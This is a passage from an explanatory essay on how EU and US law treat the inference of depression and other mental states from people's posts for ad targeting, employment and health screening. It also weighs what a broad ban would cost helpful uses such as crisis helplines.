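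Since October 2025, a separate EU law on political ads has banned targeting them online based on profiles of people's political opinions or other sensitive data. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU when the law took effect.

The Digital Services Act doesn't apply to a shop that shows ads in its own app, and it exempts the smallest platforms from its advertising rules. It also doesn't stop advertisers from reaching depressed people without profiling anybody. Zard, Goga and colleagues, in *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board’s Guidelines 3/2025*, give the example of a supplement seller that places its ads on YouTube videos titled "Coping with depression". The seller needs no personal data because it selects its audience by choosing the videos. Zard and colleagues want regulators to widen the definition of profiling to cover any attempt to estimate a person's sensitive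 traits, including estimates based on the page the person is viewing.

That proposal would address much of the problem. An ad beside a video creates no file on the viewer and doesn't follow them to other sites, so it is less intrusive than a stored depression score. But it may have the same effect on someone watching at a low moment. If the viewer clicks, the seller can also learn that this person was probably watching a video about depression.

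The Commission proposed a wider consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 12 would extend the ban on ads based on sensitive data to all traders, while platforms would stay under the existing rule. The table shows how the two laws would treat four ways of targeting ads.

| How the company chooses who sees the ad | Digital Services Act | Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act |
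|---|---|---|
| Infers depression from posts, shows the ad on a large social platform | Banned | Leaves this to the Digital Services Act |
| Infers depression from posts, shows the ad in its own shopping app | Not covered | Banned |
| Places the ad beside videos about depression | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Infers money worries from posts | Not covered | Not covered |

The last row matters because financial trouble isn't on the GDPR's list of sensitive data. A lender that offers Dana a loan after reading her 4 a.m. post about the rent would escape both rules if it relied on her money worries and not on her mood. The Commission's 2025 consultation asked about ads that exploit "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states", as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised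 ads that exploit vulnerabilities in general, but Article 12 doesn't contain one.

General consumer law may still help her. When deciding whether a sales practice is unlawfully aggressive, a court can already consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. The new proposal would add similar wording to its definition of a vulnerable consumer and prohibit harmful personalised pricing if the trader knows with "reasonable certainty" that the customer is vulnerable. Enforcement has been weak so far, and McGrath said national consumer authorities had not found the existing law clear enough to act on. Under the proposal, the Commission could investigate widespread breaches itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

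Traders would not have to collect more data to find out whether a customer is vulnerable. This would make it easier for a company to claim it didn't know a customer was vulnerable. But requiring companies to find out would be worse for privacy, since they would have to assess every customer's state of mind to prove they weren't exploiting anyone.

Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes parts of the proposal but objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that it still leaves too much of the work to users. Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions on it, and it would apply only a year after becoming law.

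### The AI Act and written emotions

The EU's AI Act contains two bans that might apply to Dana's case. One covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

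The ban would almost certainly not cover the herbal remedy ad, since buying a box of tablets is not a significant harm. An ad for a high-interest loan aimed at people in financial crisis is more likely to be covered, because the Act mentions economic situation and debt can do serious damage. Long-term depression might count as a disability, but a bad night would not. A regulator would also have to show that the system distorted people's decisions, which is hard when persuasion experiments mostly find small average effects. The ban might be easier to apply to an online casino that targets people prone to addiction, because the harm to a few people is severe.

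The AI Act's third ban, on systems that infer emotions at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons, has limited relevance to written posts. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data about people's bodies or physical behaviour, such as their faces or voices. The ban itself doesn't repeat this condition, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply it to the ban. According to the law firm CMS, the guidelines give AI that infers emotions from written text as an example of a system outside the ban.

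An employer in the EU may not use a webcam to judge whether a worker is sad, but the ban doesn't stop it from running her work messages through a language model for the same purpose. EU guidelines treat typing rhythm as biometric, so the ban would cover software that infers her mood from her keystrokes but not software that infers it from her words. This distinction is hard to justify by the harm to the worker, who could lose a promotion either way. One defence is that people choose their words but have little control over their faces, but this is weaker for classifiers, which use habits of language that people don't notice.

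The EU's guidelines aren't binding, as BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports, so a court could read the ban more widely. A practice the AI Act doesn't ban can also be illegal under other laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out. For example, an employer that scored workers' messages for depression would still need a valid exception under the GDPR.

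Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which are legal but need safeguards such as risk management and human oversight. These systems include AI that insurers use to price life and health cover. An insurer whose AI used psychological profiles to set these prices would not have to meet the requirements until December 2027.

### The United States

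Whether American law protects health data depends mostly on who holds it. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds health insurers, most health care providers and the firms that handle records for them, but not advertisers. Congress has not passed a general privacy law to fill the gap.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A JD Supra article describes sensitive inferences as a focus of the agency and an issue in its case against the data broker Kochava. In 2022, the FTC accused Kochava of selling phone location data that could reveal visits to places such as reproductive health clinics. In 2023, the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing customers' health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising, despite promising to keep it private.

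Unlike BetterHelp, which broke a promise, the company that profiled Dana never promised her anything, so the FTC would have to argue that the profiling was unfair. That means showing that it caused substantial injury, that she couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to others didn't outweigh it. One ad for a sleep remedy is unlikely to meet that test.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, comes closest to the European approach. Its definition of consumer health data covers mental health and includes information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", for example by machine learning. A company must get consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide something the customer asked for. Residents can sue under the state's consumer protection law without waiting for the attorney general to act.

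But the Act doesn't protect publicly available information, and Dana posts on a public forum. The company could argue that a score computed from public posts is exempt too. Dana could reply that she published the posts but not the score. Her reply seems stronger, since otherwise the wording on machine learning would cover only inferences from private data. However, the Act doesn't address the point directly.

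California's privacy law treats inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone, including a profile of their "psychological trends". The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose such inferences to people who ask for their data, even inferences drawn from public sources. People can use this right only if they know which company to ask.

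States that restrict the use of inferred mental states more tightly may face constitutional objections. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down, on free speech grounds, a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing. A company could make a similar argument against a ban on using inferred moods in advertising, although a person's health is more private than a doctor's prescribing habits.

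### When a classifier is a medical device

Medical device law could require the evidence of accuracy that most of these classifiers lack. In the EU and the US, software can be a medical device if it is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the EU definition also includes predicting disease. An outside body must normally assess software that informs diagnosis before it is sold in the EU. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, with exemptions for software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and for some tools that help clinicians reach their own decisions.

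Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for, which regulators judge largely from its labels, instructions and advertising. The same classifier could be a medical device when a company sells it to clinics as a depression screener, but not when an advertiser uses it to choose which product to show someone. The advertiser never claims to diagnose that person, so it doesn't have to show that its guesses are right.

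Disclaimers like those in research papers can also matter legally. A developer who states that a tool "is not diagnostic" warns users and may also keep the product out of medical regulation. The statement alone isn't always enough. A company that printed it in small type under the slogan "detects depression early" would have trouble persuading a regulator that the tool had no medical purpose.

### Platform terms and their enforcement

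Platforms restrict what outsiders may do with their users' data. Felzmann and Kennedy quote Facebook's terms from 2015, which banned automated collection without permission and required anyone who collected users' information to obtain their consent. Twitter's developer rules went further and prohibited developers from inferring or storing sensitive characteristics of individual users, including their health and political beliefs. They allowed analysis of groups if the developer stored no personal data such as usernames.

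Advertising platforms and AI companies have also added restrictions. In January 2022 Meta removed ad targeting options that referred to sensitive topics, including health causes, political beliefs and religion. Google bars advertisers from using mental health conditions to target personalised ads. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using its models to profile people or infer sensitive attributes, but those policies don't stop people from doing so with freely available models on their own computers.

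These terms restrict outsiders far more than the platforms. Felzmann and Kennedy observed that a social network can easily avoid this obstacle because it already holds its users' posts. They doubted that Facebook's stated purposes at the time, such as personalising its services and improving its ads, were explicit enough to cover analysing users' mental health.

Most evidence on enforcement comes from failures that became public, such as Kogan's collection of Facebook data and the Zurich experiment on Reddit. A platform can detect mass downloading, but it can't see what a developer later computes from the downloaded posts. A developer with permission to study how people discuss football can also score the same posts for depression without sending the platform another request.

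Users are badly placed to notice breaches. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell people the main reasons why they are seeing an ad, but Zard and colleagues found that the explanations on YouTube, X, Facebook and Instagram were inconsistent and incomplete. YouTube's explanation was often just "Because of your interests". In one experiment with YouTube profiles that had opted out of personalisation, the explanations mentioned only age and general location, although search terms had triggered the ads. Someone who searched for help with depression and then saw a supplement ad would have been told that the ad was based on her age and general location.

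They recommend that platforms disclose the actual values they used, such as "interest: budget travel", and say whether the advertiser or the platform chose them. Dana would then see "interest: sleep problems" beside the ad. This would help regulators catch forbidden targeting, although a platform could still give an inferred sensitive trait a harmless-sounding label.

### What a broad ban would cost

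The main argument against a broad ban is that it would also prevent helpful uses of these inferences. The Digital Services Act already prevents one. It counts a paid message as an advertisement even if the sender has no commercial purpose, so a charity may not pay a platform to show its helpline to people whose posts suggest depression. Most respondents in Ford's survey supported this kind of advertising. A platform that shows a helpline on its own initiative isn't running an ad, because nobody has paid for it.

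The GDPR can also discourage platforms from looking for people in danger, as Facebook's decision to exclude the EU from its suicide-risk detection suggests. The law has an exception for protecting someone's life, but for health data it applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Most people who post about suicide are able to consent, even if nobody has asked them. Writing about the law that preceded the GDPR, Felzmann and Kennedy similarly thought that wanting to offer advice before someone has recognised a problem "falls short of being necessary".

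If the alerts save lives, some people die because the alerts are kept out of a region of about 450 million people. Nobody outside Meta can estimate how many without knowing what happened after each referral. The charity's loss is probably smaller, because it can advertise its helpline beside videos about coping with depression, as the supplement seller does. It would still miss people like Dana who never watch such videos.

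Public health research faces fewer restrictions. The GDPR allows research on sensitive data under EU or national laws that provide safeguards, and regional estimates don't require anyone to keep scores for named people. Twitter's rules also distinguished between studying groups and labelling individuals. But researchers usually have to score individual posts or accounts to produce a regional estimate, so a ban on inferring mental states would prevent these estimates too. Researchers could still produce them under a rule against keeping individual scores or using those scores to choose what someone sees.

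Lawmakers could also exempt crisis messages from the advertising ban, but they would have to decide who qualifies. A company selling online therapy could claim as sincerely as a charity that it is preventing suicide. Limiting the exemption to free services that public health bodies have approved would exclude most sellers, but people who don't want anyone to infer their mood, whatever the purpose, would still object.
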